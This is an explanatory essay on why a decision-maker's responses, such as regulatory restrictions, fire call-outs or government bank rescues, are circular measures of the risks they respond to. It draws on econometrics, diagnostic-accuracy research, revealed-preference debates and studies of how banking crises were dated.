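# Circularity when a decision-maker's responses are used to measure the risk it responds to

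## What does it mean to measure a risk by the response to it?

Many risks are invisible until they cause harm, and people often judge how large they are by what an authority has done about them. This becomes circular when someone uses that measure to predict or guide the same authority's decisions.

Suppose an analyst wants to forecast whether a regulator will restrict a new type of delivery drone. Accident data are thin, so the analyst scores the drones' danger by counting the restrictions the regulator has already placed on drones and similar machines. There were eight in the last five years and two in the five years before, so the score has quadrupled, and the analyst forecasts another restriction. The forecast may well come true, but the analyst can't tell from the count whether drones have become more dangerous or the regulator has become quicker to act after a change of minister, a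 new statute or a bigger budget.

### Fires, alarms and fire engines

A fire brigade is a simpler example with the same structure. The underlying risk, R, is the danger that exists whether or not anyone acts on it, in this case the chance that a given building is on fire. The response, D, is what a decision-maker does about the risk, in this case whether the brigade sends an engine. The action threshold, c, is the level of perceived risk at which this particular decision-maker acts. In the simplest version, D = 1 (the brigade sends an engine) when the perceived risk is at or above c, and D = 0 otherwise. Cost, law, staffing and politics all help to set c, so two brigades that protect identical buildings can send engines at quite different rates.

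An indicator is an observable quantity used to estimate or forecast the underlying risk. A ringing fire alarm is one, and a fire brigade's yearly number of call-outs is another. The number of call-outs is a response-based indicator because it counts the brigade's own decisions, whereas the alarm is set off by smoke. A trigger is a condition, chosen in advance, that sets off an action or an assessment when it is met. For example, a brigade might have a rule that it sends an engine whenever a person phones to report a fire.

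A threshold for responding can change while the danger stays the same. On 29 October 2024, as *Keeping Communities Safe* (2024) announced, London Fire Brigade stopped attending automatic alarms in most non-residential buildings during the day unless a person also called to report a fire. Automatic alarms had accounted for 52,000 calls in 2023/24, or 40 percent of all the incidents the brigade attended, and it recorded fewer than one percent of the non-residential ones as fires. Those figures imply about 130,000 incidents in the year. If the new policy removed, say, 13,000 of them, call-outs would fall by a tenth, and anyone who used call-outs as a measure of fire would report that London had become a tenth safer, although only the threshold c had changed. Comparisons between cities have the same weakness, since almost all other UK fire services already had such a policy when London announced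 its own.

An independent measurement, M, is a reading of R that, at any given level of risk, does not depend on D or c. For instance, inspectors could check a random sample of buildings for fire damage each month, whether or not an engine had gone to them.

### Three uses of a response

An analyst can use a response in three ways. It can be the outcome to predict, as when a drone maker wants to know whether a government will ban its product. It can be part of the indicator, as when the indicator counts past restrictions. It can also trigger an assessment, as when the drone maker promises to re-examine its product's safety if any government restricts it.

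Each use is defensible by itself. A brigade planning next winter's shifts can sensibly start with last winter's call-outs, because it needs to predict its own response, meaning how many engines will go out. A 2026 review of AI systems that read dental X-rays, *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, makes a similar point about medical tests. If a model's readings agree with experts' labels for the same X-rays, that is adequate evidence that the model finds dark areas around the root of a tooth as an expert would, but it is a mistake to describe that agreement as detection of the disease.

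Problems arise when one response fills two of the roles. If restrictions are both the outcome and an ingredient of the indicator, the analyst is using the regulator's behavior to forecast that same behavior, and the score can stop measuring the danger it is named after. If the restriction the analyst wants to predict also triggers the assessment, the assessment starts too late to inform that decision. If a restriction triggers the assessment and then counts within it as evidence of danger, a ban that came from an election promise will both start the assessment and raise the assessed risk.

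### Two neighboring problems

The closest familiar idea is Goodhart's law. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) quotes its popular form, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the effect as a collapse, under optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. Such a measure may have worked well until people began optimizing for it, whereas a count of restrictions mixes the danger with the decision-maker's willingness to act from the start, even if only the analysts know about the count.

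Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) define a self-defeating forecast as one that causes itself to be incorrect, in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Their example is a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads policymakers to introduce social distancing or vaccination, which then prevents many of the cases. That forecast defeats itself only if someone acts on it, but the drone analyst's score would have the same flaw even if no one saw it.

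### Older names for the fault

Researchers in psychology, medicine and economics have each found and named this fault. Their terms don't mean exactly the same thing, but all cover cases where two pieces of information that should be separate share a source.

Personnel psychologists call this problem criterion contamination. A criterion is the standard against which they check a test, such as later job performance. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, defines contamination as "introducing extraneous elements into the criterion", in a list that goes back to Brogden and Taylor in 1950. The text's example is a supervisor who rates an employee's decision-making after learning that the employee had a top score on a reasoning test. The score influences the rating, so the test appears to predict performance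 partly because the supervisor knew the result. The list also includes criterion deficiency, the omission of pertinent elements. A tally of restrictions is deficient too, because it omits every danger on which the regulator never acted.

Diagnostic researchers call this circularity incorporation bias. They measure a test's accuracy by comparing it with a reference standard, the best available verdict on who has the disease. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021), incorporation bias arises when the test is part of that standard, and it inflates both sensitivity (the share of sick patients who test positive) and specificity (the share of healthy patients who test negative). The paper cites a study of how well X-rays and CT scans reveal a faulty shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the neurosurgeons' decision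 to operate on the shunt, which they made after looking at the same images. The study used a response to measure the disease, much as restrictions are used to measure danger in the drone case.

Suppose a scan carries no information about the patient and is equally likely to come out positive or negative. Surgeons follow it in 60 percent of cases and decide the other 40 percent on evidence unrelated to the scan. The scan matches their decision every time they follow it and, on average, half the time when they don't, so it agrees with them in 80 percent of cases.

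The overlap can also be complete. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* examined the research behind a police procedure for recognizing people under the influence of drugs. In all three studies, the field sobriety test was both the test being evaluated and the reference standard for impairment.

Pooling more studies of this kind does not remove the circularity. A 2026 review, *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation*, examined a method from traditional Chinese medicine in which practitioners classify stroke patients partly by how the tongue looks. The definitions of the syndromes either included the tongue signs or did not clearly exclude them. The review concluded that this overlap might inflate the measured accuracy to an unknown degree, and that no adjustment in the pooled analysis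 could restore the missing independence. Independence does not guarantee accuracy, however. The dental review notes that a three-dimensional scan read blind is independent of the ordinary X-ray but has a sensitivity of only 0.89 to 0.91 when compared with tissue samples.

Econometricians have the broadest term, endogeneity. Antonakis, Bendahan and colleagues (2014), in *Causality and Endogeneity*, define it as a correlation between an explanatory variable and the error term, the part of a model that holds every unobserved influence on the outcome. In their example, a hidden shooter fires a rifle at a disk flying across the sky, and the shot causes a loud crack and shatters the disk. A philosopher who doesn't know about the shooter watches 50 trials. The disk almost always shatters after a crack and never shatters without one. The correlation is 0.92, and she wrongly concludes that the sound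 breaks the disk.

For the drone analyst, the regulator's readiness to act is the hidden shooter. Let y be the regulator's next decision, x the danger score and z the readiness to act, which is high when c is low, and suppose that

y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z + e,

where e is the error term. If the analyst leaves z out, and z rises with x at a rate γ, the estimated effect of the score is no longer β₁ but β₁ + β₂γ. The two are equal only if readiness has no influence on the decision (β₂ = 0) or no link with the score (γ = 0). With a score made from past restrictions, neither is likely, because a regulator that is readier to act will have restricted more in the past and will restrict more in the future. The score can therefore look like a strong predictor even when β₁ is zero, meaning that it adds nothing to what readiness already explains. More data will not cure this: as Antonakis and colleagues explain,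 such an estimate fails to converge on the true value however large the sample grows. The forecasts may still be good for as long as the regulator's readiness stays the same, but that does not turn the score into a measure of danger.

Economists have applied the idea directly to governments. *Unnatural Experiments?* (2000), a study of workers' compensation benefits in US states, considers the possibility that state policymaking is purposeful action that responds to economic and political conditions. If it is, researchers may have to identify and control for the forces that changed a policy to get an unbiased estimate of its effects. One of the study's methods uses political variables for this purpose, in the hope that politics shifts the policy for reasons unconnected with the outcome being studied. Such shifts help researchers measure the policy's effects, but they distort any estimate of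 a danger's size that is based on the policy.

### Why people use responses anyway

People measure a risk by the response to it mainly because the response is easier to measure. Restrictions have a date, a text and a place in the public record, so anyone can count them. But if the accident feared from a new technology is rare or has never happened, there are too few cases to count, and the estimate depends on expert judgment that others may dispute. SIOP notes a similar tradeoff in workplaces between what is easy to measure and what may be more meaningful. Forecasters have a strong reason to use responses, because each of their questions needs a resolution criterion, a rule specifying which observable event settles it. "Drones will become dangerous" has no such criterion until the forecaster picks an event, such as the regulator publishing a ban by December 31.

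Sometimes the response is the best measure available. Pavlou and colleagues consider the surgeons' decision a reasonable standard for the shunt study because no independent one existed, and the researchers who ran that study acknowledged that they might have overestimated sensitivity. A response can also be informative about the danger, since regulators often see accident reports and company files that outsiders do not. But that information is hard to separate from everything else that went into the decision. Economists faced this problem when they dated banking crises by government rescues, and it arises again in plans to let government action trigger an assessment of AI risk.

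## Why can a decision not be predicted from itself?

The fire brigade's threshold rule is enough to reproduce the drone analyst's problem. Suppose a regulator reviews delivery drones every December and restricts them (D = 1) if the risk it perceives, p, is at or above its threshold c. Let R be the probability of a fatal accident in the coming year, and assume at first that the regulator judges it correctly, so p = R. Real regulators make mistakes, but this assumption rules out misjudgment as the cause of the problem.

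### A perfect fit with no forecast

Suppose an analyst builds an indicator, X, that equals 1 in any year when the regulator restricts drones and 0 in any other year. X matches the regulator's decision in all twenty years of records, far more often than any accident statistic would. But if a drone maker asks in June what the regulator will do in December, X can't help, because the analyst won't know this year's value until the regulator decides.

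The analyst could instead fill the blank with last year's value. That creates a different indicator, whose accuracy depends on how often the regulator repeats itself, so the score of twenty out of twenty doesn't apply to it.

The defect is harder to see when the decision is only one of several components of an index. Suppose the regulator restricts drones in half of all years, and the analyst's index is the average of D and a coin toss (1 for heads, 0 for tails). Over a long record, the correlation between the index and the decision is about 0.71. But in June, before the regulator decides, the analyst has only the coin toss, which has zero correlation with the decision. To find out how well an index forecasts, the analyst has to recompute it for each past year using only what was available before that year's decision, then compare it with the decision.

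### A grave danger or a nervous authority

The same model also shows why an analyst who gives up on forecasting still cannot infer the size of the danger from the decision.

| Situation | Risk R | Threshold c | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest danger, nervous authority | 0.3 | 0.2 | Restricts |
| Grave danger, tolerant authority | 0.7 | 0.6 | Restricts |
| Modest danger, fairly tolerant authority | 0.3 | 0.4 | Does nothing |
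| Grave danger, very tolerant authority | 0.7 | 0.8 | Does nothing |

An authority may or may not restrict drones at a risk of either 0.3 or 0.7, depending on its threshold. Comparing countries by their restrictions can therefore rank their risks in the wrong order. An authority with a threshold of 0.2 restricts drones at a risk of 0.3, while one with a threshold of 0.8 tolerates a risk of 0.7.

A longer record doesn't help, because the model can exactly reproduce any series of decisions from any guesses about the yearly risk, as long as each guess lies strictly between 0 and 1. This only requires setting the threshold below the guessed risk in every year with a restriction and above it in every year without one. Each additional year of decisions adds another threshold that can be chosen in the same way.

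If the threshold c is constant from year to year, we can infer from the record that every year with a restriction must have been riskier than every year without one. We still can't infer how high the risk was, because adding 0.4 to both the threshold and each year's risk would leave every decision unchanged, provided the numbers stay below 1.

Even if the regulator sometimes misjudges the danger, an analyst cannot work out the risk from its decisions alone. Suppose the risk it perceives scatters around the true value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. It then acts in 84 percent of cases whether the risk is 0.3 and the threshold 0.2, or the risk is 0.7 and the threshold 0.6. An analyst with a million decisions could estimate that percentage to within a tenth of a percentage point, and would learn that the risk exceeds the threshold by one standard deviation of the regulator's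 errors, but not whether the risk was 0.3 or 0.7.

*Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) works through the same problem for individual choices. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which experimental economists have taken as evidence of a widespread preference for fairness. Manski considered six types of proposer. Three care only about their own money and three care equally about both players' payoffs, and within each group the proposers differ in how likely they think a responder is to accept a low offer. With $12 to divide, Manski's formulas give offers of $3, $6 and $6 from the selfish types and $6, $6 and $8 from the fair-minded ones, so four of the six types offer an even split, including two of the selfish ones.

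One of the selfish proposers believes that the chance of acceptance rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for an offer of $6. This proposer thinks an offer of $4 has a 50% chance of being accepted. It would leave the proposer $8, so it is worth $4 on average. An offer of $6 is sure to be accepted and is worth $6. The selfish choice is therefore an even split, which an observer can't distinguish from a generous one.

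In this game the proposer's preferences correspond to the threshold, and the proposer's expectations about the responder correspond to the perceived risk. Economists have usually avoided the difficulty by assuming that people's expectations are objectively correct, which leaves only preferences to infer. Manski considers that assumption often "implausible in the extreme", because people forming expectations face the same shortage of data as the economists studying them. The drone analyst couldn't use the assumption anyway, because it requires knowing the correct expectation, and the analyst would therefore already have to know R.

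A wrong assumption about expectations can also lead to a wrong conclusion about preferences. Manski gives the example of young people deciding whether to stay in education. If they ignore their own ability when they estimate the returns to schooling, but a researcher assumes they consider it, the researcher may conclude that they don't care about the returns at all. Similarly, an analyst who wrongly assumes that a regulator has seen an accident report may mistake the regulator's ignorance for a high tolerance of danger.

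Manski's remedy is to ask people directly for their expectations, expressed as probabilities. According to Koşar and O'Dea, economists who model how people decide have still relied on data about choices in almost all cases, although a growing literature uses data on expectations as well or instead. Similarly, an independent measurement of the risk a regulator faces would help an analyst recover c.

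### When past decisions forecast future ones

A forecaster who knows only what a regulator did last year can often predict this year's decision quite well, and this is consistent with the threshold model. Laws stay in force until someone repeals them, officials whose job is to write drone rules keep writing them, and ministers are slow to abandon policies they have defended in public. If these habits lead a regulator to repeat its previous decision 90 percent of the time, a forecast of "same as last year" will be right that often. A drone maker would have good reason to use that forecast when planning next year's production.

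That accuracy comes from the regulator repeating its past behavior, which it can do whatever happens to the risk. In the following series the risk doubles over six years while the regulator does nothing.

| Year | Risk R | Threshold c | Decision D | Forecast (last year's D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
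| 5 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

The forecast is right every year from year 2 to year 6. Anyone who used the decisions to measure danger would have reported in year 6 that drones were exactly as safe as in year 1. In year 7 the risk passes the threshold, the regulator acts, and the forecast fails for the first time, in the year when a drone maker most needed it. The same person would now report that a danger had appeared suddenly, although it had been growing steadily.

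A change in the threshold could have produced the same record of six zeros followed by a one. If the risk had stayed at 0.48 in year 7 and a new minister had lowered the threshold to 0.45, the regulator would still have acted and the forecast would still have failed.

Restrictions may persist partly because the danger does. A hazard that is high this year will often be high next year, and a regulator with a steady threshold will act in both years. In that case, past restrictions carry information about the danger. But a regulator that renews a ban on drones every year because they are still dangerous leaves the same record as one that renews it out of routine, so the analyst needs evidence other than the decisions to tell the two apart.

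Economists depend on a similar stability when they use old choices to predict new ones. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes how they fit a utility function (a numerical ranking of the options) to observed choices, then use it to infer what people would choose from sets of options that have not been observed. The paper also discusses Sam, who eats a full spoon of wasabi paste, mistaking it for avocado cream. Anyone who inferred that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful would probably predict Sam's future behavior wrongly. Similarly, if a regulator bans a drone because of a faulty crash report, an analyst who expects the ban to continue will be wrong as soon as the regulator finds the error, even though neither the real danger nor the threshold has changed.

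### What a reader can learn from the decision

How much anyone learns about the danger from a decision depends on what that person knew beforehand. Let S stand for all the information about the danger that the regulator has when it decides, such as inspection reports and accident files. Its decision depends on S and on other considerations, U, such as its budget and the date of the next election. Assume that U has no connection with the danger, even for someone who knows S. Then

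I(R; D | S) = 0.

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much, on average, learning D reduces uncertainty about R for a reader who already knows S. Once S is fixed, D can vary only because U varies. Since U is unrelated to R, each possible level of risk is as probable after a restriction as after a decision to do nothing, so the conditional mutual information is zero.

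Suppose there are 1,000 drone models, 500 dangerous and 500 safe. Inspectors write a bad report on 400 of the dangerous models and 100 of the safe ones. The regulator restricts 90 percent of the models with bad reports and 30 percent of those with good reports. The exceptions in both groups are made for political reasons unrelated to safety.

| Inspection report | Regulator's decision | Dangerous models | Safe models | Share dangerous |
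|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Restricts | 360 | 90 | 80% |
| Bad | Does nothing | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Good | Restricts | 30 | 120 | 20% |
| Good | Does nothing | 70 | 280 | 20% |

The regulator has the reports, so its own decision gives it no further information about whether a model is dangerous. A model with a bad report has an 80 percent chance of being dangerous whether or not the regulator went on to restrict it. An outsider who has not seen the reports can learn something from the decision, because 65 percent of restricted models (390 of 600) are dangerous, compared with 50 percent of all models.

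Information theorists measure such differences in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. The inspection report provides about 0.28 bits of information about whether a model is dangerous. The restriction provides about 0.10 bits on its own, but adds nothing once the report is known. It can never provide more than the report does, because it depends on the danger only through the report.

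A regulator that overlooks this will count its evidence twice. Suppose it restricts a model after a bad report, sees a published danger index rise as a result, and treats the rise as independent evidence. If it gives the index the weight that an outsider could properly give the restriction, its odds that the model is dangerous rise from 4 to 1 to about 7.4 to 1, or from 80 to 88 percent, even though there has been no new inspection.

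The equation holds only if S includes everything the regulator knew about the danger. Someone who knows less, such as a minister who never read the inspection report, can still learn about the danger from the officials' decision. If the officials relied partly on what a colleague saw at a crash site, that observation belongs in S, and a reader who has only the written file can also learn from the decision.

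The other considerations must also be unrelated to the danger. Suppose makers of dangerous drones lobby harder than makers of safe ones. Among models with bad reports, those that escape restriction are then more likely to be dangerous than those that don't, so even a reader with the full file should take the decision into account. The equation also concerns only the risk at the time of the decision, since a restriction may well change the later risk.

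### The economists' dispute about preferences

Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about a similar circle, in which an economist infers from a diner's vegetarian order that the diner prefers vegetarian food, then explains the order by that preference. The dispute goes back to 1938, when, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to "start anew" and rid economics of the last traces of utility analysis. Beck explains that most economists at the time thought they could observe choices but could not measure utility. The analyst who counts restrictions because nobody can observe the danger has much the same motive. In the theory of revealed preference that grew out of Samuelson's proposal, according to *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, choice comes first and a preference ordering is just a formal representation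 of it.

If a preference is only a pattern in someone's choices, it can't also cause those choices. The economist's explanation of the diner's order then amounts, in Beck's words, to "I chose the vegetarian option because I chose the vegetarian option".

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen is one of the best-known critics of revealed preference theory, beginning with *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). As *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* summarizes his argument, saying that behavior reveals a preference presupposes an internal state for it to reveal. The behavior may not express that state, because people sometimes act strategically and may even want to hide what they prefer. Governments can do this too, for example by playing down a danger to avoid a panic.

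Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as objectives, values or norms. In one of Sen's examples, a dinner guest declines an apple when it is the last one in the basket but takes one when there are two. These choices look inconsistent until one learns that the guest thinks it rude to take the last apple. Likewise, a regulator that restricts one drone and ignores another that is equally dangerous may be erratic, or it may be applying a statute that covers only the first. An analyst can't tell which from the two decisions alone.

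Samuelson's modern followers reply that Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory is harmless because the theory doesn't deny that people have motives. Hédoin (2016) assesses their case in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2019) responds directly to the charge of circularity by rejecting the view of explanation behind it. Vredenburgh recommends a unificationist account, in which a theory explains facts by bringing many of them under a few general patterns. On this account, a single preference ordering that fits hundreds of a shopper's purchases could explain them even if it were only a summary of them.

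Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, also defends the theory but concedes that economists must take some account of mental states when they describe a person's options. On this view, Sam chose something that Sam took to be avocado cream.

These defenses may well succeed for preferences, but they don't help the drone analyst. A revealed preference theorist can hold that a preference is a pattern in choices, so describing the pattern leaves nothing more to measure. But the risk of a fatal drone accident would exist even if the regulator had never made a decision, so it isn't a pattern in the regulator's decisions. A threshold rule that fits the regulator's whole record might unify its decisions in Vredenburgh's sense, and might forecast the next one for as long as the regulator's habits last, but it would describe the regulator's behavior rather than measure the risk.

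An older essay, *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, denies that inferring people's desires from their actions is circular. It argues that human action is by its nature motivated by desires, so an observer who sees the action can deduce the desire. Even if this is right, danger cannot be deduced from a restriction in the same way. A regulator that restricts drones must have had some reason, but the reason need not be that the drones are dangerous.

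## What happened when banking crises were dated by government rescues?

Economists who study banking crises have worked for decades with data much like the drone analyst's. The underlying risk is distress in a country's banks, the response is a government rescue, and the action threshold is the amount of distress a government will tolerate before it steps in. Bank losses are hard to see from outside and rescues are public, so the standard lists of banking crises are largely lists of what governments did. Economists used these lists for years to study what makes banks fragile.

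### How economists compiled the lists

Gerard Caprio and Daniela Klingebiel compiled an early and influential list of banking crises in 1996. They defined a crisis as financial distress in which the banking system has negative net worth, meaning that the banks together owe more than their assets are worth (Chaudron and de Haan, 2014, *Identifying and dating systemic banking crises*). But Caprio and Klingebiel lacked balance sheets that valued those assets at market prices, so they relied heavily on expert judgment to decide when a system had become insolvent.

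Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, who published another widely used list, dated crises by events. A crisis began with a run that led to the closure, merger or public takeover of a bank. If there was no run, it began when an important bank closed, merged, or needed a takeover or large-scale government help, and other banks followed. Reinhart and Rogoff rejected three direct measures of distress. Share prices were unavailable for unlisted banks, changes in deposits would miss any crisis without a run, and countries counted bad loans under different accounting rules.

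Luc Laeven and Fabian Valencia's database makes the government's response an explicit condition for a systemic banking crisis. The current edition, Laeven and Valencia (2026), *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, covers 1970 to 2025 and keeps the earlier definition, which "emphasizes both significant signs of financial distress and substantial policy interventions". In its summary of the paper, the Lebanese bank Credit Libanais describes the second condition as significant intervention "in response to significant losses in the banking system".

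Chaudron and de Haan report that the 2013 edition applied this definition by counting a crisis as systemic if the government had taken at least three of six kinds of measures, such as freezing deposits or nationalizing banks. A crisis with fewer measures could also qualify if losses were severe, meaning that bad loans exceeded 20 percent of all loans, bank closures exceeded 20 percent of banking assets, or the public cost of restructuring exceeded 5 percent of GDP. Only bad loans can pass their threshold without the authorities doing anything.

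For the 2026 edition, Laeven and Valencia used text-analysis tools to find candidate episodes, then checked each one against the definition. The tools may catch episodes that earlier searches missed. But if a government does little, a crisis can qualify only if its losses pass one of the thresholds, so a milder crisis without a rescue stays off the list.

Boyd, De Nicolò and Loukoianova (2010), in *Banking Crises and Crisis Dating*, examined four lists: an earlier version of Reinhart and Rogoff's, an earlier version of Laeven and Valencia's, one by Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache, and an update by Caprio and Klingebiel with two colleagues. All four grew out of the 1996 list. Their compilers relied almost entirely on government sources, such as bank regulators and central banks, and in virtually all cases recorded a government's response to a perceived crisis.

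Lists of banking crises often give different dates for the same events. Caprio and colleagues date the American savings and loan crisis, a wave of failures among mortgage lenders, from 1988 to 1991. Reinhart and Rogoff put its start in 1984, and Laeven and Valencia record only 1988.

For each pair of lists, Boyd and colleagues calculated the share of all crisis start years that appeared on only one of the two. It ranged from 23.0 to 49.5 percent. The pair that disagreed most, Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache against Reinhart and Rogoff, had 46 start years in common and differed on 45. All four lists agreed on only 41 start years, although each contains between 69 and 84 crises.

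Chaudron and de Haan made a similar comparison for 99 countries from 1976 to 2004, counting every year of each crisis. Caprio and colleagues' list of systemic crises matched Laeven and Valencia's in 89 percent of country-years (one country in one year). Because most years are calm on any list, two unrelated lists with the same numbers of crisis years as these would have matched in 76 percent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two lists match only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they match perfectly, was 0.54.

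Economists could disagree just as much about the size of bank losses, so these differences don't prove that the lists measure rescues. To test whether they do, Boyd and colleagues needed a measure of bank distress that wasn't based on the government's actions.

### Separating the shock from the rescue

They started with a simple model of a banking industry. Banks take insured deposits, lend to entrepreneurs whose projects may fail, and hold government bonds. A systemic bank shock occurs, by definition, when the banks' combined profits, π, turn negative. The government then repays depositors, but it may need l periods to find out that the banks are insolvent, so its response in period t is

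D = 1 if π in period t − l was below zero, and D = 0 otherwise.

This is the fire brigade's threshold rule with a delay. The shock may come from failing projects, weak demand for loans or a withdrawal of savings. In the model, each of these reduces lending, deposits and profits and raises interest rates on loans. Economists can therefore look for shocks in banking data without using records of rescues.

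Boyd and colleagues did this first with annual data for up to 91 countries from 1980 to 2002. They had no figures for total bank profits, so they used lending and deposits. A country had a lending shock in any year when its real bank lending growth was in the lowest 25 percent of all observations, or the lowest 10 percent in a stricter version. They defined deposit shocks the same way, using the growth of deposits relative to GDP.

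The authors reasoned that if the lists dated crises to the year of the shock, last year's shock should not help to predict this year's entry on a list. But after a lending shock, the odds that a country would be in crisis the next year were between 1.4 and 2.2 times as high, depending on the list and the cutoff, and the association was statistically significant for all four lists. Deposit shocks were much weaker predictors and were at least marginally significant in only two of eight regressions. The authors suggested that depositors may learn of the trouble late, or may not react if the government guarantees their money. They concluded that the lists record policy responses that lag behind the shocks.

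The test is less decisive than it looks because these regressions count every year of a crisis, not just the first. Crises on the four lists last between four and five years on average, so a collapse in lending during the second year helps to predict the third, even if the list has the right starting date.

Boyd and colleagues also used the accounts of about 3,000 banks in emerging and developing countries from 1993 to 2004. They classed a bank as distressed if the sum of its profits and equity capital, divided by its assets, was in the lowest 5 or 10 percent of all observations. They then tried to predict whether a bank would be distressed in the same year that its country was on a crisis list. Distress in the previous year raised the odds of this outcome roughly fourfold. However, the bank's current distress is part of the outcome, and a bank that was in trouble last year is likely to be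 in trouble this year, so some association would appear even if the lists had assigned crisis years at random. The result is therefore weaker evidence of late dating than the size of the effect suggests.

### The deposit insurance finding

The distinction between shocks and rescues matters most for research on deposit insurance, a promise by a government or public fund to repay depositors if their bank fails. In 2002, Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache reported that banking crises were more likely in countries with deposit insurance, and later studies confirmed it. Economists read this as evidence of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Insured depositors have little reason to watch what their bank does with their money, so the bank can take more risks with it.

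A list of rescues could produce the same finding even if deposit insurance created no moral hazard. Suppose bank shocks hit 20 of 100 countries with deposit insurance and 20 of 100 without it. Governments that have promised to repay depositors have to act when banks can't, so suppose they step in after 15 of their 20 shocks, while the other governments step in after 6. The list will show crises in 15 percent of the insured countries and 6 percent of the uninsured ones. An economist who treats it as a record of shocks will conclude that insurance makes crises two and a half times as likely, when it has only made rescues more likely.

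Boyd and colleagues ran the same regression on the four lists and on their four measures of shocks, controlling for economic growth, inflation, bank concentration and other conditions. In the table below, an odds ratio above 1 means the outcome was more likely in countries with deposit insurance. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from 1 as the one shown if insurance made no difference.

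| Outcome | Odds ratio for deposit insurance | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis, Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache | 1.8 | 0.07 |
| Crisis, Caprio and colleagues | 3.8 | 0.002 |
| Crisis, Reinhart and Rogoff | 1.7 | 0.20 |
| Crisis, Laeven and Valencia | 3.0 | 0.004 |
| Lending shock, lowest 25% | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| Lending shock, lowest 10% | 1.4 | 0.28 |
| Deposit shock, lowest 25% | 1.1 | 0.79 |
| Deposit shock, lowest 10% | 1.8 | 0.16 |

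Deposit insurance is significantly linked, at the 10 percent level, with crises on three of the four lists and with none of the shocks. Boyd and colleagues concluded that it makes a government more likely to respond to a shock but does not make the shock more likely. On this reading, earlier researchers had identified when governments step in and mistaken that for what makes banks fragile. A government might cut back deposit insurance if it thought the insurance created moral hazard, but it would have no reason to if it had learned only that insurers pay out.

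The two halves of the table differ less than the count of significant results, three against none, suggests. The odds ratio for the most severe deposit shocks is 1.8, the same as for the Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache list, and it misses significance only because the estimate is less precise. These regressions fail to show that insurance makes banks more fragile, but they don't rule it out. In the data on individual banks, insurance had no significant link with shocks or with the outcomes built from the lists. The authors left that discrepancy for later research.

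The claims in *Banking Crises and Crisis Dating* became more moderate between its 2009 and 2019 versions. The first version, Loukoianova, De Nicolo and Boyd (2009), held that the lists of crises measure lagged government responses "rather than the occurrence of crises per se". It called the effects on responses "totally different" from the effects on shocks, which the 2010 version softened to "frequently quite different". The journal version, Boyd, De Nicolò and Rodionova (2019), says the measures of shocks "complement" the lists and recommends using both.

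The 2019 paper finds that deposit insurance and wider government guarantees don't affect the probability of a shock but do raise the probability of a policy response. It describes this as consistent with the earlier literature. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache's correlation between deposit insurance and crises still stands, but it now reflects how likely governments are to intervene.

The 2010 paper also challenged a finding about competition, but the results were less clear. Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine had reported in 2006 that crises were less likely where a few large banks dominated the market, which suggested that competition makes banking less stable. In the country data, Boyd and colleagues found that all four kinds of shock were more likely in concentrated systems, and that concentration had no significant link with crises on any of the lists. But they could essentially reproduce the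 2006 result using its exact sample and specification. The conflict may therefore be due as much to the choice of countries and control variables as to the use of rescues as a measure.

### Bank shares as an alternative

Lending data are also an imperfect measure of distress. Firms borrow less in a recession even if their banks are healthy, and controlling for economic growth in the regressions only partly corrects for this. The looser cutoff labels a quarter of all observations as shocks by construction, while the four lists put between 13 and 18 percent of country-years in crisis, so the cutoff probably includes many ordinary downturns. Boyd and colleagues also had to use one cutoff for all countries because they had too few years of data for each, so a country whose lending normally swings widely will appear to have more shocks.

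Lending also depends partly on the government's response. If a government rescues its banks quickly enough to keep them lending, the shock may never appear in the annual figures. Boyd and colleagues recognized the general problem and named better measures, unaffected by government action, as a priority for future research.

Baron, Verner and Xiong (2018), in *Identifying Banking Crises*, made a related criticism of lists based on interventions, pointing out that governments don't always respond when banks are in distress. They instead used bank share prices, which Reinhart and Rogoff had considered and rejected. Shareholders bear a bank's losses before depositors and other creditors do, so its share price should fall early. The published version of their study, *Banking Crises Without Panics* (2020), covers 46 countries from 1870 to 2016. The economists copied many of the early prices by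 hand from newspapers such as the *Berliner Börsen-Zeitung* and the *Japan Times*.

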